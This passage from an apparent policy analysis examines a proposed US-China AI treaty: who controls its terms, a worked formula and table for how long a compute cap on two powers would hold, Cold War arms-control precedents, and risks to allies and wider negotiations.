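Scher and colleagues want few governments to control the terms because the terms will need frequent changes. If better methods cut the computing operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, a limit on operations set in January would be out of date by December. Two governments could lower it in a few weeks. When more governments hold vetoes, one of them can obstruct changes, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Scher and colleagues also argue that the Council should reflect actual power,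 because no AI agreement can work without the United States and China.

The case for a small Council is weaker on two points. First, either member could still veto changes, so a quarrel over Taiwan could freeze the limits just when they needed to change. Second, other countries would have to accept a ban on advanced training from the two states that already have the best models. The drafters expect them to join once they understand the danger, and suggest offering security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses, with sanctions if necessary. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered a similar division unfair, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

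Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told the news agency AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The drafters accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, so they propose to start with confidence-building and transparency. A working incident channel would be a reasonable first step of that kind, and it would not commit either country to the rest of the proposal.

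### A worked example of a two-party cap

Suppose the United States and China limited their own training runs and left everyone else free. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the yearly efficiency gain. Let *f* be the largest run that an outsider can afford, as a fraction of the capped run. Let *g* be the factor by which the computing needed for a given ability falls each year. After *t* years, that ability needs only 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> of the original computing. Outsiders reach it when this equals *f*, which gives:

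*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

Scher and colleagues cite research that puts *g* at about 3, which means the task takes 33% of the original computing after one year, 11% after two, and less than 4% after three. An outsider with a twentieth of the capped computing (*f* = 0.05) would need to wait 2.7 years to do the task. A coalition that pooled enough chips to reach a fifth (*f* = 0.2) would need to wait 1.5 years.

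| Yearly gain, *g* | Years if *f* = 0.05 | Years if *f* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China halted without global enforcement, the next country would catch up with them in "a couple of years". They estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

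The result measures how long a given level of danger stays confined to the two powers. It does not mean that outsiders would overtake them. If the cap covered only computing, American and Chinese developers would use the same better methods to keep improving their capped models, which is why the draft treaty also restricts research.

The formula holds *f* constant, but outsiders could raise it by buying more chips. If their largest run doubled every year, the 2.7 years would shrink to 1.7. The two powers could also lower *f* by refusing to sell chips abroad, as the United States already does with some countries. Outsiders could do little about this for years, because they have no large-scale substitute for American chip designs.

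The value of *g* is an average of past progress, and some single inventions have brought much larger gains. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of average progress. AI systems that do AI research could raise *g* further. A ban on publishing new methods would lower *g* for outsiders, who learn much of what they know from American and Chinese papers.

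The formula also doesn't account for theft or publication of a capped model's weights, either of which would reduce the delay to zero. And it assumes that outsiders start below the cap, which they wouldn't at the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. About 320 H100 chips could complete a run of that size in 90 days, and many companies outside the two powers own far more. A strict cap on two countries would therefore fail immediately unless other countries joined, while a cap near the current frontier could leave some time to bring them in.

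### How the tracks could help each other

Other states also contributed to arms control during the Cold War. Finland and Austria took turns hosting the first strategic arms talks, in Helsinki and Vienna. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, scientists from many countries began working out how to detect underground nuclear tests from seismic readings. They ran trial networks for two decades, and their work became the basis for monitoring the comprehensive test ban that governments agreed to in 1996. When West Germany's 72 Pershing missiles became an obstacle to the 1987 treaty, Chancellor Helmut Kohl offered to scrap them.

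The testing network of ten governments could take on the scientists' role for AI. Bessent said he expected the two powers to exchange best practices for testing models before release, and the network has already published some. Abiri argues in a Caixin column that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. European and Korean law already contains partial answers that American and Chinese officials could start from.

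Neutral inspectors would be harder to find. Neither power would readily let the other's engineers into its laboratories, so a third country's testers might be more acceptable. But the United States belongs to the network and China doesn't. Singapore has skilled testers, but it belongs to the American-led Pax Silica. Switzerland has a better claim to neutrality but much less experience testing frontier models. A government that wanted this role would need to build up its technical staff and stay out of some groups it might like to join.

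Washington and Beijing disagree about involving other countries. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the talks to let more countries be heard, while Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation". China also has its own interest in reaching more countries. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington sought AI talks because it feared losing ground after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Chan gives nearly the opposite explanation, that Trump feels free to talk because he believes the United States is ahead. There is little public evidence for the Chinese explanation, which makes Beijing and its partners look good.

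### The risk of a finished bargain

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The other members objected that the text required them to give up nuclear weapons and required almost nothing of the superpowers. Because the treaty was useless without their signatures, they obtained stronger promises of help with civilian nuclear power and a new article committing the parties to negotiate on disarmament. Washington and Beijing would also need other states' cooperation to cap AI training, but not to exchange warnings or share the market for chips.

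A loose bilateral understanding could weaken negotiations elsewhere. Governments have until 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the United States could argue that its agreement with China on "major" operations makes a treaty unnecessary. Bessent's sentence includes none of the safeguards that governments recommended at A Coruña. But if both presidents understood it as he did, it has the support of the two countries whose practice matters most.

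Allies also have reason to worry about what the two powers might concede to each other. The same small group of officials has AI safety, tariffs, rare earths and chip exports on its agenda. Washington has pressed the Dutch for years to stop ASML from selling certain chipmaking machines to China. If Washington relaxed its own chip controls as part of a wider deal, ASML would have lost those sales for a policy the United States had dropped.

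Wider groups can also damage the bilateral talks. The United States announced new chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, and China threatened countermeasures the next day. The meeting went ahead, perhaps because both leaders wanted it to. A similar clash between less friendly presidents could prevent the incident channel from getting its first real test.

Notice of AI accidents that affect them may be the smallest useful thing other states could request. After Chernobyl, governments accepted a duty to notify any country that radiation might reach. Washington and Beijing could make the same promise for AI incidents without admitting other countries to their talks. An American company's AI agents entered Australia's data portal, so Australia would be well placed to ask for this.
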